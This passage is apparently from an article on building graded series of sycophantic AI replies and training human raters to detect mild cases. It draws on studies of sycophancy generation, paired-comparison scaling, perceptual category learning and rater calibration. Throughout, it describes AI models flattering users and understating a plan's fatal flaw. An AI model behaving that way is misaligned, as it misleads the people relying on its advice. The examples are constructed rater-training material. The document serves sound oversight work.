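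Edits can also leave noticeable traces. If the writer swaps in the level 5 sentence but leaves a later remark about "stopping the losses", the reply contradicts itself, and a rater can catch it without understanding the plan. Someone has to reread the whole reply after each edit. The writer should also rework the faultless replies, for example by paraphrasing the sentence about price, so that raters can't identify the faulty ones by signs of editing.

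### Outputs generated at set strengths

A language model can write a whole series quickly, and its replies will at least sound like a model's. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) generated seven levels of sycophancy to look for features inside a model that become steadily more active as the behaviour gets stronger. The study did not train raters.

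In their prompts, a user described their background and opinions and then asked a multiple-choice question to which the user's own answer was easy to guess. The procedure was:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered under an instruction to be balanced and neither overly agreeable nor dismissive. This reply was level 0.
2. The researchers gave the model its own reply and told it to make the reply more agreeable, enthusiastic and complimentary. The result was level +1.
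3. They repeated this with the newest reply each time to get levels +2 and +3.
4. Starting again from level 0, they asked for three increasingly dismissive rewrites, which became levels −1, −2 and −3.

With 25 prompts, this produced 175 replies. An AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash), rather than a group of people, then checked the order by scoring each reply from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy).

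| Intended level | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −9.22 | 1.31 |
| −2 | −8.52 | 2.76 |
| −1 | −5.78 | 5.64 |
| 0 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| +1 | 9.70 | 0.51 |
| +2 | 9.88 | 0.33 |
| +3 | 9.50 | 2.69 |

The rank correlation between intended level and score was 0.887, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. This is not strong support for seven levels, because a judge that could tell only three groups apart would reach 0.93 by giving one low score to all the dismissive replies, a middle score to level 0 and one high score to all the sycophantic replies.

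At the sycophantic end, the scores look like a single group. Level +1 is already at 9.70, and level +3 scores slightly lower than level +2. The "mild" replies also read like the stronger ones. One calls a barista who collects records a "genius in residence" and switches to capital letters. The small spread at levels +1 and +2 doesn't show that the judge was precise, because scores were capped at 10.

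The series is least dependable around the point where sycophancy begins, which is where training needs it most. The spread is widest there, at levels −1 and 0. Level 0 should supply the faultless examples, but its median score was 8, so the judge found many of these replies clearly sycophantic. Raters taught that these replies are faultless would learn to accept sycophancy.

Bohacek and colleagues also tested whether the judge was consistent. They had it score 30 replies five times at each of three randomness settings, and the correlation stayed near 0.88. But these replies came only from levels −3, 0 and +3, which are easy to tell apart, and a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified replies from those three levels as rejecting, neutral or sycophantic, and matched the intended label 54% of the time. Either Gemini classified them poorly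 or many level 0 replies weren't neutral, and people would have to read the replies to find out which.

The rewriting raised some parts of sycophancy much more than others. On a scale from 0 to 4, an AI judge's mean score for overt flattery rose from 1.20 at level 0 to 4.00 at level +1 and stayed there. The mean score for failing to correct false assumptions was 0.16 at level 0 and never exceeded 0.32. This is probably because the model's instructions were to keep the core information and adjust the tone. Applying the method unchanged to the meal-box reply would add compliments but might leave the warning about the loss intact.

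A better instruction for the meal-box series would be to state the loss slightly less plainly and keep the length, tone and compliments the same. A person should check the level 0 reply before the rewriting begins. Even then, the model may take steps that are too large.

Verbal instructions seem to control small differences poorly. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) compared two ways of making a language model play patients with cognitive impairment. In one, the researchers described the severity in the prompt. In the other, they steered the model by altering its activations and set the severity by how often they did so. Evaluators then ranced dialogues by degree of impairment, three at a time. On the study's measure of control over severity, steering scored 0.93 and prompting scored 0.50 when people did the ranking.

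Steering requires access to a model's activations, which a developer has for its own models. It may suit sycophancy less well than impairment, because the writer would need a direction for understating a flaw, not just one for flattery. The researchers also left gaps between the fixed severity levels to make the levels easier to distinguish, but the borderline cases in those gaps are valuable for finding a detection threshold.

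People seem to be less certain about mild cases. In *The Average Patient* (2026), five graduate students without clinical training read 64 interviews with AI-played patients and rated how often each patient had various symptoms of depression. The researchers had set the correct answers beforehand. The students marked 22% of all ratings as unsure, but 35% of those where the correct answer was "several days", the lowest frequency above none. A series therefore needs more examples just above level 0 than at the top.

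### Ordering replies by paired comparison

Whatever their source, the replies need to go through people who know the fatal flaw. These judges see two replies at a time and choose the one that understates it more. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, turns their choices into positions on a scale:

P(i worse than j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Here b_i and b_j are the severities of replies i and j, and P is the probability that a judge finds i worse. If the severities are equal, P is one half. Rearranging the equation gives the gap between two replies:

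b_i − b_j = ln[P/(1 − P)]

The gap is the log-odds that a judge finds i worse, so it is measured in logits, as in the Rasch model.

Suppose judges find the level 2 reply worse than the level 1 reply in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3, and the gap is ln 3 = 1.10. They find level 3 worse than level 2 in 18 of 20, so the odds are 9 and the gap is ln 9 = 2.20. With level 1 set at 0, level 2 is at 1.10 and level 3 is at 3.30. The second step is twice as large as the first, even though the labels go up by one each time.

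A writer can divide the large step by adding a reply between levels 2 and 3. Ideally, judges would find the new reply worse than level 2 in 15 of 20 comparisons and better than level 3 in 15 of 20. Each gap would then be 1.10, for a total of 2.20. For now, the new reply can be labeled level 2.5.

The writer can also test the model by having judges compare levels 1 and 3 directly. The odds for the two steps multiply (3 × 9 = 27), so judges should find level 3 worse in about 19 of 20 comparisons. If they do so in only 14, the three replies probably don't fit one scale, and the writer should reconsider what the series is grading.

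Twenty comparisons per pair are enough to catch replies that are clearly in the wrong order, but they give only a rough idea of the spacing. If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.1 to 2.1 logits for the first gap and about 0.7 to 3.7 for the second, so the gaps might be equal. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same proportions, the second gap would be larger than the first by 0.3 to 1.9 logits (95% interval), which is good evidence of unequal spacing.

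If all 20 judges choose the same reply, the formula gives an infinite gap. The writer then knows only that the replies are far apart, and needs a reply between them to measure the distance. It is therefore better to compare mostly replies at neighbouring levels, with a few two levels apart as a check.

Comparing replies fixes only the differences in severity between them, so the scale's zero is arbitrary. The mildest reply in a set might still be faulty, and no number of comparisons within that set would reveal it. Someone has to check each level 0 reply against the written description of an adequate answer. The scale also doesn't measure how hard a reply's fault is to spot, because the judges already know what is wrong with it.

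### What side-by-side judging adds

Comparing replies side by side has uses beyond supplying data for the equation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of two translations was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

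The clearest benefit was consistency. When two translations contained the same error, a translator working on one at a time often marked it in one and overlooked it in the other. These are the shares of common errors that translators marked in the same place, with the same type and severity:

| Languages | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 24% | 67% |
| English to German | 40% | 78% |

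Consistency also improved for pairs of translations that the translators had not seen together, though by about half as much. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations may have sharpened the translators' own standards.

Side-by-side marking also turned up subtle errors. In a sample of 50 Chinese-to-English segments from one translation system, many of the accuracy errors that translators marked when they saw translations side by side had gone unmarked when they saw one at a time. Part of the overall rise in accuracy errors came from translators reclassifying errors from other categories, such as style.

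Agreement between translators rose less. When they marked errors side by side, it went from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Song and colleagues say the increase for experts was not significant. They collected the single judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so practice or other changes over time may explain some of the differences.

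Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking them one at a time, but it produced the most ties, at 19% and 16% of segments. Ties are most likely between close neighbours near the onset. For a graded series, it seems worth having judges mark the words that made one reply worse, at least for levels 0 to 2. If they mark a compliment when they should be comparing how the replies treat the loss, the writer can see that the pair needs rewriting. A forced choice avoids ties, but then judges should be able to say they were guessing.

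### Cues that give the level away

In the replies by Bohacek and colleagues, style changed along with the level. The rate of hedging words such as "perhaps" fell from 0.006 at level 0 to 0.001 at level +1. Positive wording increased, and mean length fell from 454 tokens (words or parts of words) at level 0 to 370 at level +3. Bohacek and colleagues describe these changes as modest and note that length doesn't rise steadily across the seven levels. But a rater separating level 0 from level +1 needs only a difference between those two, and missing hedges would often be enough.

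An assertive tone can make people miss errors. In the same study as the misplaced responses, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models from 2023 write cautiously or assertively. Annotators looked for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves. Compared with the researchers, the annotators underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 5 percentage points for cautious text, 16 for ordinary text and 22 for assertive text. The models are out of date and the researchers' own labels were not an unbiased standard, but the experiment shows why tone should not vary with severity in a series of examples.

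It also shows how hard it is to change tone alone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims that could be wrong. Simpler language made outputs seem less assertive. A writer who asks a model to make a reply sound more confident has to check whether the content has changed too.

Oliveira and colleagues found related habits in a study of more recent chatbots. Their evaluators, all academic researchers, tended to reward long answers and large numbers of references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist. For a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini's answer had 1,551 words and Le Chat's had 386, with no matching difference in quality. The study had only three evaluators and did not vary length and references separately, so it can't show how much each cue mattered. But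 it suggests that research experience does not reliably prevent these habits.

The simplest way to match levels is to start from one reply and change as little as possible. For each plan, the writer can keep every version within about 10% of the same length and use the same number of compliments, references and hedges. At level 1, the hedge "probably" is part of the defect because it softens the warning. The other versions can hedge about something harmless, such as when to advertise, so that raters can't tell the level by counting hedges.

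Style should vary independently of severity. If every reply were written in the same bland style, raters would never practise on the confident or long-winded replies they will meet later. The writer could use each style about equally often at each severity level, so that some accurate replies are warm and assertive and some bad ones are dry and cautious.

Another method is to keep the reply the same and change the plan. "The price is right, and you're ready to launch" is a level 5 failure when a box that sells for $9 costs $12, but it can be faultless when the box sells for $12 and costs $9, and the rest of the plan is sound. The length, tone and praise are identical, so a rater can tell the two cases apart only by reading the plan. Such pairs also keep raters from learning that every favourable reply is sycophantic.

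Before using the series, a developer can test whether a simple statistical model can predict each plan's level from only its length and the number of hedges, compliments, exclamation marks and similar features. If the model predicts well on plans it hasn't seen, the writer has left a cue in the series. Poor predictions are weaker evidence that the series has no cues, because people may notice one that nobody thought to count.

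### A specification

Such a series has no established size. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) gives one precedent for dividing it into practice and unaided rating. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 70 interviews, seeing the true severity score after each, and then rated 187 more without seeing the scores. The study did not construct the interviews as a graded series, so its numbers are only a rough guide.

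For the business-plan example, a workable series might look like this. The sizes are illustrative, not tested recommendations.

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 20 | 80 different ones |
| Faulty replies | 6 per plan, one each at levels 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 per plan |
| Faultless replies | 6 per plan, 3 to the flawed plan and 3 to a repaired version | 1 per plan, to the flawed or a repaired version |
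| Total replies | 240 | 160 |
| Replies each rater sees | up to 240 | 80, one per plan |

Half the examples are faultless in order to measure false alarms. Raters would need far fewer to learn what a good reply looks like. A rater who flags 4 of the 40 faultless replies in the test has an observed false-alarm rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 24%. With only ten faultless replies, the estimate would be almost useless. The even split is for training and testing, and doesn't reflect how often replies are faulty in ordinary use.

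The 40 faulty replies in each rater's test should cluster near the onset, for example 12 at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 4 at each of the remaining levels. In training, raters need to see every level for every plan so that they can compare one level with the next.

The plans should fail for different reasons. If the flaw were always a price below cost, raters would learn only to compare price with cost. The training plans could cover four kinds of flaw, such as a price below cost, too few customers, a missing legal permission and dependence on a supplier who has not agreed to take part. A quarter of the test plans should have a fifth kind that raters haven't practised on.

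To check the spacing, judges could compare each pair of neighbouring levels five times in each training plan. With six steps between levels in each of the 20 plans, that makes 600 comparisons, or 100 per step when the plans are combined. Combining them assumes that a given step is about the same size in every plan. Within a single plan, five comparisons can reveal only gross mistakes. Judges can then place each faulty test reply by comparing it with training replies at its intended level and at the levels on either side.

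The developer should assign each plan to either training or the test before anyone writes the replies. A rater who sees the meal-box plan in training and again in the test already knows about the loss and doesn't have to find it. For the same reason, different groups of raters should see the faulty and faultless replies to each test plan. The people who order the replies should not take the test. The developer also needs new plans for a second test and for replacing examples when models change.

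## Training the raters

The developer must still decide in what order to show raters the 240 training replies. Raters could start with replies that endorse a hopeless plan outright and work towards those that only soften the warning, or they could start with the softened warnings, since people miss those. Psychologists have compared such orders mostly using tones, lines and simple pictures, so their findings may not fully apply to written replies.

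### Starting with obvious examples

One method, called fading, exaggerates the difference between two categories at first and then gradually reduces it. In *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning*, Pashler and Mozer ran seven experiments with students to compare fading with practice at full difficulty from the start. Students practised for 480 trials with feedback, and then all took a 160-trial test at full difficulty without feedback.

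In the first experiment, students had to say whether a tone was longer or shorter than half a second. One group always heard tones of 470 or 530 milliseconds. The fading group began with 400 and 600. After each mistake the computer widened the gap by 20 milliseconds, and after three correct answers in a row it narrowed it by the same amount, though never below the gap in the test. The second experiment used the same procedure with line lengths. The third narrowed the gap on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the student was doing.

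In the fourth experiment, students sorted cartoon demons into "Old World" and "New World". Only horn height mattered, but eye size, brightness and the presence of a nose also varied, and nobody told the students which feature to use. The fifth repeated this with a larger difference in horn height. In the sixth, the researchers told both groups about the horns halfway through practice. In the seventh, the category depended on the saturation of the demons' colour, which is hard to put into words, and students knew only that colour mattered.

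| What students had to judge | Advantage of fading in the final test, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Length of a tone | 1.7 |
| Length of a line, gap adjusted to performance | −3.2 |
| Length of a line, fixed schedule | 1.0 |
| Horn height, not told | 20.1 |
| Horn height, not told, larger difference | 30.6 |
| Horn height, told halfway | −5.6 |
| Colour saturation | 9.9 |

Only the two large advantages for horn height and the one for saturation were statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, students who practised at full difficulty scored 49% in the test, no better than guessing. Fading raised practice scores even in experiments where it made no difference to test scores, so a trainer who judges a course by practice scores would overrate fading.

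Pashler and Mozer conclude that fading mainly helps people discover which feature matters. They discuss a mathematical analysis by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) of how this could work. In that analysis, the learner starts with every rule of the form "the category depends on this feature, with the cut-off here" and drops any that an example contradicts.

Suppose a rater is unsure whether the defect is understating the flaw or paying compliments, each scored from 0 to 1. The rater sees a faultless reply with invented scores of 0.4 for understatement and 0.3 for compliments, and a faulty one with 0.6 and 0.8. The cut-off between faultless and faulty could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 for understatement, a range of 0.2, or from 0.3 to 0.8 for compliments, a range of 0.5. More rules about compliments than about understatement fit both replies, so the rater has some reason to look at compliments,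 even though the defect is understatement.

If the two replies had instead scored 0 and 1 for understatement, every cut-off for understatement would still be possible, and a rule based on compliments would seem less likely. A faultless reply that scored 0.9 for compliments would then eliminate the remaining compliment rules. After that, examples near the cut-off are the most useful, because they show where it lies. Under this analysis, the teacher should move on to hard examples sooner when there are fewer features to rule out.

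A developer can tell raters that the defect is understating a plan's fatal flaw. The sixth experiment suggests this could remove most of the advantage of starting with obvious examples. But a rater who knows the definition still has to find the flaw in each new plan and decide whether the reply conveys it. That is harder than looking at a demon's horns, and may be closer to the saturation task, where knowing that colour mattered was not enough.

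Exaggerating the defect is different from adding a hint and later removing it. A trainer who adds a hint might print the faulty sentence in red at first and let the colour fade over several sessions. While the red is there, a rater can answer correctly without reading the plan. Pashler and Mozer warn that fading out an added hint has a mixed record. In one careful study with pigeons, it worked less well than trial and error.

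### How easy the start should be

Hearing experiments suggest that gradual practice does more than direct listeners' attention to the right feature. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning*, told listeners to judge the speed of a rising sound and reminded them on screen in every trial. Each listener practised with low-pitched and high-pitched sounds. The difference in speed shrank over the session for one pitch range and stayed small for the other.

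The 20 listeners in the analysis did better in the range where they had practised gradually, by about half a standard deviation. If fading only taught people to attend to speed, both ranges should have benefited equally. In a second experiment, 18 experienced listeners returned the next day and picked the faster of two consecutive sounds. They too did better in the gradually trained range, including with sounds shorter than those they had practised on. Both experiments were small, and the first result was only just significant, but they are a reason not to assume that a good definition makes the order of examples irrelevant.

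The benefit was also partly specific to the sounds people had practised on. Likewise, with the business plans, a rater who worked gradually through replies about prices below cost might not carry the skill over to missing licences. It is safer to include every kind of flaw at each stage of difficulty.

Easy examples alone are not enough. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people learned to tell apart dot patterns that differed in their spiral angle. One group practised only on very different patterns, and was close to perfect from the first session, with little left to learn. Another group practised on similar patterns. Both groups improved on a test with similar patterns, but the second improved more. The order of examples also seems to matter. In *Temporal Dynamics in Auditory Perceptual Learning*, Church, Mercado and colleagues (2012) played people birdsong at different speeds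 before a test. People who went from easy to hard were the most accurate on the difficult comparison. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, those who heard the songs in the reverse order did worst.

Training can also start with trials that are too easy. In *Easy-to-hard effects in perceptual learning*, Church, Mercado and colleagues (2019) measured how large a difference each listener needed to answer about 71% of trials correctly, then compared five levels of initial difficulty set relative to that measurement. In both of their listening tasks, starting at an intermediate level helped more than starting with very easy or hard trials.

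Nobody knows how easy the first examples should be when training raters on written replies. A reply that congratulates the user on a plan to lose $3 a box is probably too easy if every rater rejects it at a glance. A developer could start with replies whose flaws most untrained people catch but some miss, and quickly move a rater to harder examples if they catch everything.

### Ranking difficulty without a physical scale

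So far "easy" has meant a large gap on a known scale, such as milliseconds. Severity levels can't replace that scale as a measure of difficulty, because a severe failure may be well hidden. A rater who hasn't done the arithmetic may miss the level 4 reply, which doesn't mention price, more often than the level 2 reply, where "the margin on each box looks tight" at least prompts the rater to check the costs.

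Photographs of skin pose the same problem, because no single quantity makes a melanoma hard to recognise. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, estimated difficulty from judgements of similarity. They had 237 images, 120 of melanoma and 117 of harmless marks, and a dermatologist had checked the diagnoses. The procedure was:

1. People without training saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two that looked most like it. In all, 112 people judged 3,024 such displays.
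2. A program placed the images in a space where similar ones lay close together.
3. For each image, the program added up its similarity to other images with the same diagnosis and divided this by its similarity to all other images. The result is the image's ease.

An image surrounded by others with the same diagnosis has an ease near 1. Suppose a melanoma has four neighbours, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two other melanomas, and 0.8 and 0.3 to two harmless marks. Its ease is 0.9/2.0, or 0.45, so it looks slightly more like the harmless marks and is likely to mislead people.

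The estimates predicted errors well after people had been trained. The correlation between an image's estimated ease and the share of people who got it right rose from 0.15 before training, which could easily be chance, to 0.66 afterward.

Roads and colleagues then trained 62 students with 96 images, divided into easy, medium and hard thirds. Half the students went from easy to hard and half from hard to easy. Each student made 384 judgements and was told after each one whether it was right. Both groups improved substantially, and by about the same amount, on a test with other images.

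The order did make some difference during training. In the middle third, when both groups saw the same medium images, students who had started with easy ones did clearly better. Two weeks later, they had also lost less of their accuracy on easy and medium images, though not on hard ones. Raters are trained to catch subtle failures, which correspond to the hard images, so this is only limited support for starting with easy examples.

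The study had no untrained group, and all three tests used the same 48 images, rotated. Some of the overall improvement could therefore have come from seeing the images again. This would not explain a difference between the two orders, because both groups took the same tests.

For replies, it may be simpler to measure misses directly. Pashler and Mozer suggest having a panel of reasonably competent people classify natural examples and starting the training with those they classify most accurately. Suppose 20 people who will not be raters judge replies to the training plans, each seeing a given plan only once. If 18 catch the failure in the level 5 reply, 15 in the level 2 reply and 9 in the level 4 reply, the trainer should show the replies in that order. (These counts are also invented.) Similarity judgements would need fewer competent people, but people may call two replies similar because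 they have the same length or tone.

### The argument for starting with hard examples

*Initial training with difficult items facilitates information integration* (Spiering and Ashby, 2008) provides the main evidence for training from hard to easy. People learned to sort striped patterns into two categories, with the patterns presented in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or random order. When an easily stated rule separated the categories, the three orders worked equally well. When people had to combine the stripes' width and angle in a way that is hard to describe, those who began with the hardest patterns did much better.

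Their explanation is that easy examples let people succeed with a bad rule. In the task that combined two cues, someone who used only the width of the stripes and ignored their angle would classify all the easy patterns correctly, but only 80% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones. People who start with easy patterns have no reason to give up this rule, whereas people who start with hard ones soon find out that it fails.

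This matters for model failures because they usually combine several cues too. Whether "the price is right" is a defect depends on the plan as well as the reply. If the early training examples are all either gushing endorsements or sober criticism, a rater can get every answer right by treating enthusiasm as the defect. The rater may have practised this shortcut many times before it fails on a sober reply that hides the plan's loss.

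The finding has not replicated well. Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017), in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, tried to reproduce it in four experiments, with 170 people in the final analyses. The first repeated the original procedure up to the point where both groups sorted the same medium patterns. The second replaced the striped patterns with lines, and the feedback tones with written messages because the original's higher tone for wrong answers might have confused people. The third showed each line for only about a third of a second, to keep scores low enough for a difference to show. The fourth repeated the whole original experiment.

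In all four, people did about equally well in the second block whether they had begun with easy or hard items. Edmunds and colleagues calculated that the data were 11 to 20 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was a difference of roughly the size that Spiering and Ashby had reported.

One part of the original result remains open. In the last block of the fourth experiment, which mixed all the patterns, the group that had begun with hard items scored about 5 points higher, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the difference was real. That group had just practised on easy patterns and the other on hard ones, so the advantage could come from the most recent practice instead of the first. Edmunds and colleagues consider the original finding a probable false positive.

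They showed only that starting with easy items did no harm, not that it is better. A more recent experiment, *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2026), supports gradual training for a task in which no single cue is useful on its own. In it, 200 people watched a cloud of coloured dots, most of them moving up or down. The correct key depended on colour and direction together. For example, people had to press one key for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and another key for the other two combinations.

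Everyone had 100 practice trials and 16 hard test trials. The researchers made practice harder by having more of the dots move at random. They divided people into four groups of 50, and counted how many in each answered more than 65% of the test trials correctly:

| Practice | Share above 65% in the test |
|---|---|
| Gradually harder | 60% |
| Hard throughout | 30% |
| Same trials as the gradual group, in random order of difficulty | 40% |
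| One half of the colour and direction combinations first, then the other half | 16% |

The gradual group was significantly more accurate than each of the others. Strittmatter and colleagues did not include a group that went from hard to easy, so the experiment does not directly test Spiering and Ashby's claim. It took about five minutes, so it can't show what happens over weeks of practice.

The fourth group's result is the most useful for designing a course. Its members saw, for instance, mostly yellow dots early on and mostly blue dots later. At the end of practice, 63% of them were above the 65% mark, but few could do the full task. While the dots were yellow, direction alone gave the answer, and when the dots turned blue, the rule reversed.

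A course on business plans would make the same mistake if it spent one day on hopeless plans and the next on sound ones. On the first day, raters could get every answer right with the rule "favourable replies are faulty". Mixing hopeless and repaired plans from the beginning makes this shortcut fail at once, even on obvious examples. It also addresses Spiering and Ashby's concern, whether or not their finding is right. If the plans are mixed this way, going from obvious to subtle examples seems the better choice, though the evidence for it is moderate and none of it comes from written replies.

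### Feedback and a shared standard

In the test after the colour experiment, Pashler and Mozer's fading group fell from 68% correct at the start to 57% at the end. The gains may have faded because the test gave no feedback, but the test also lacked the easier colour differences included in practice. Pashler and Mozer also describe work by McCandliss and colleagues (2002), who taught Japanese speakers to distinguish the English sounds r and l. Difficulty that adapted to the learner helped somewhat more than fixed difficulty when learners received feedback, but neither was particularly effective without it.

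Feedback of "correct" or "wrong" is enough for tones, where there is only one thing to hear. A rater who misses the defect in a reply about a business plan needs to know why. Good feedback would give the agreed severity level, mark the words that understate the flaw, and show the calculation that reveals the loss. If the reply leaves out the warning, there are no words to mark, so the feedback should show the missing sentence from the level 0 reply.

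Employers and medical schools often use frame-of-reference training for people who assess others' work. The trainer explains what to judge and describes typical behaviour at each level of performance. Trainees then rate examples, and the trainer discusses where their ratings differ from those that experts agreed on beforehand. In *Rater training revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues pooled the experiments on this method and found that it improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average. That would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

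These studies usually measure accuracy by how closely raters match the experts' ratings, so raters who adopt the experts' blind spots also score as more accurate. Many of the experiments also had students rate short videos of scripted performances, in which the differences were clearer than in ordinary work.

Discussion can correct both the raters and the labels, provided that the raters commit to their ratings first. In an invented example, six raters independently rate the reply "the margin on each box looks tight", which has an agreed severity level of 2. Four choose level 1, one chooses 2 and one chooses 4. The rater who chose 4 argues that users will take "margin" to mean there is a profit, when there is none, so the reply is worse than no reply. The leader may be able to explain why the agreed level is 2. If not, the reply should go back to the people who put the series in order.

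If the raters had talked before choosing, the other five might have followed a confident colleague. A calibration workshop, in which raters judge the same outputs and discuss their differences, nearly always makes them agree more about those outputs. But they can remember the answers, so a second round with the same outputs mostly measures memory. To find out whether the raters now share a standard, the leader has to give them new replies about new plans and collect their judgements before anyone speaks.

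### Keeping reference examples in view

A rater's memory of level 2 can shift after a morning of level 4 replies. Reference examples give raters something fixed to compare with. Gerratt, Kreiman and colleagues tested this idea with voices in *Comparing Internal and External Standards in Voice Quality Judgments* (1993). Listeners rated how rough a voice sounded, either on an ordinary five-point scale or on one with a recorded voice illustrating each point. They agreed better when they could play the reference voices.

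The arrangement of the examples also matters. Lee et al. (2025) used 23 problems in which people had to work out a concept about how the parts of a picture relate, from pictures that did or didn't fit it. People learned faster when earlier pictures stayed on screen, sorted by whether they fitted the concept. They also learned faster overall when the problems ran from easy to hard than when they came in random order, but the sorted display helped with either order. Because each problem had its own concept, the ordering result is weak evidence about how to order examples of a single defect.

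To judge whether a reply understates a flaw, raters have to compare what the plan implies with what the reply tells the user. A reference sheet could show one plan with its flaw stated in a sentence at the top, faultless replies on the left, and faulty ones on the right in order of severity. Both sides should include warm and blunt replies so that raters don't learn to judge by tone. Side-by-side comparison made translators more consistent about which errors they marked, and the sheet lets raters compare every new reply with the examples in the same way.

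A single plan on the sheet would encourage raters to look for its wording. Two plans with different flaws are better, but raters won't read a sheet that takes ten minutes to read. If raters will have the sheet at work, they should also have it during training and testing. Otherwise, trainers should take it away in the later part of training, so that raters learn before the test how much they rely on it.

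### Short briefings and long experience with AI text

Researchers have trained people on a different task, telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues tested people on stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained people did no better than chance at recognising text by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The researchers then tried three short trainings: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. The best raised accuracy to only 55%, and none significantly improved accuracy across all three kinds of text.

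Models have changed so much since then that the figures are only of historical interest. But newer results suggest that people can learn the task with enough practice. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. These readers noticed words that models often use, but they also commented on formality, originality and clarity.

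Frequent use may have taught them this. However, nobody had assigned them to use chatbots, and people who write a lot and read closely may be more likely both to use chatbots often and to notice odd prose. Majority voting hides individual readers' mistakes, so a single reader would probably do worse.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that feedback teaches people. In this experiment, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right, and the others had to wait until the end. Those with immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Those without immediate feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most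 sure. The programmers who handed over faulty code with high confidence made a similar error, and this experiment suggests that people can get better at judging their own accuracy if they regularly find out that they were wrong.

Recognising machine text is still a poor analogy for finding failures in it. All the replies in the meal-box series could come from the same language model, and the cues that identify machine text would then be the same at every severity level. Raters need to learn to disregard some of these cues, such as a polished and agreeable tone.

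No published controlled trial appears to have trained raters on a graded series of language-model outputs and then tested whether they noticed milder failures. The evidence above supports parts of the method, but in other settings, so a developer who adopts it should plan it as an experiment.

### A plan for four sessions

For the business-plan series, 20 plans with 12 replies each could fill four sessions of five plans (60 replies). Every session would include all four kinds of flaw. The numbers and times here are illustrative.

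Before the first session, the leader explains the defect and how it arises. Raters learn to read the plan first, write down in one sentence whether it has a fatal flaw and, if so, what the flaw is, and only then read the reply. They learn this step because, in the experiment with the coding agent, most people who missed a defect had never produced the evidence that would have exposed it.

The first reply a rater sees for each plan is the most valuable, because it is the only one they judge without knowing the plan's flaw. Feedback on that reply reveals the flaw, so the other 11 replies give the rater practice in judging how far each one understates it. The first replies therefore get gradually harder from session to session.

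| Session | First reply to each plan | The other 11 replies | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faultless, or faulty and missed by few people in the pilot | Most obvious first, with faultless ones mixed in | After each reply |
| 2 | Faultless, or faulty and missed by some | Most obvious first, with faultless ones mixed in | After each reply |
| 3 | Faultless, or faulty and missed by many | Mixed order | After each plan |
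| 4 | Faultless or faulty, of any difficulty | Mixed order | After all 60 replies |

About half of the first replies should be faultless, and some of those should answer a repaired version of the plan. Different raters should start with different replies to the same plan, so that one odd example doesn't mislead the whole group.

If a rater gets all five first replies right in session 1, the start was probably too easy, and the leader can give them harder ones in session 2. Five judgements are too few for the trial-by-trial adjustment that Pashler and Mozer used. Over the whole course, each rater gets only 20 chances to find an unknown flaw, and the reply is faulty in about ten of them. Further replies to the same plans won't add to these chances, so more practice of this kind requires more plans.

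If raters take five minutes to read a plan and judge the first reply, and one minute to judge each of the other 11, a plan takes 16 minutes and a session of five plans takes 80. Another half hour is enough to discuss the replies on which raters differed most. Four sessions take a little over seven hours, compared with the roughly 40 hours the International Olive Council recommends for tasters. Spreading the sessions over two weeks would let the leader see what raters forget in between.

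Feedback becomes rarer towards the end because raters at work will seldom learn whether they were right. If accuracy falls sharply in session 4, the leader should add another session before testing anyone.

To learn whether the graded series is worth the effort, the developer could randomly assign raters to three groups. The first would follow the plan above. The second would judge the same 240 replies with the same feedback, but in random order. The third would spend the same seven hours on the written definition and on rating ordinary outputs, followed by discussion. All three groups would then judge replies to new plans directly after training, and replies to a different set of new plans two weeks later.

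## Testing the mildest defect a rater can detect

After training, raters take a test on plans they have not seen. They read one reply per plan, get no feedback, and either flag the reply for understating the plan's fatal flaw or let it pass. Their results depend on their skill, but also on the order of the replies and how readily they flag anything.

### Fixed orders and adaptive tests

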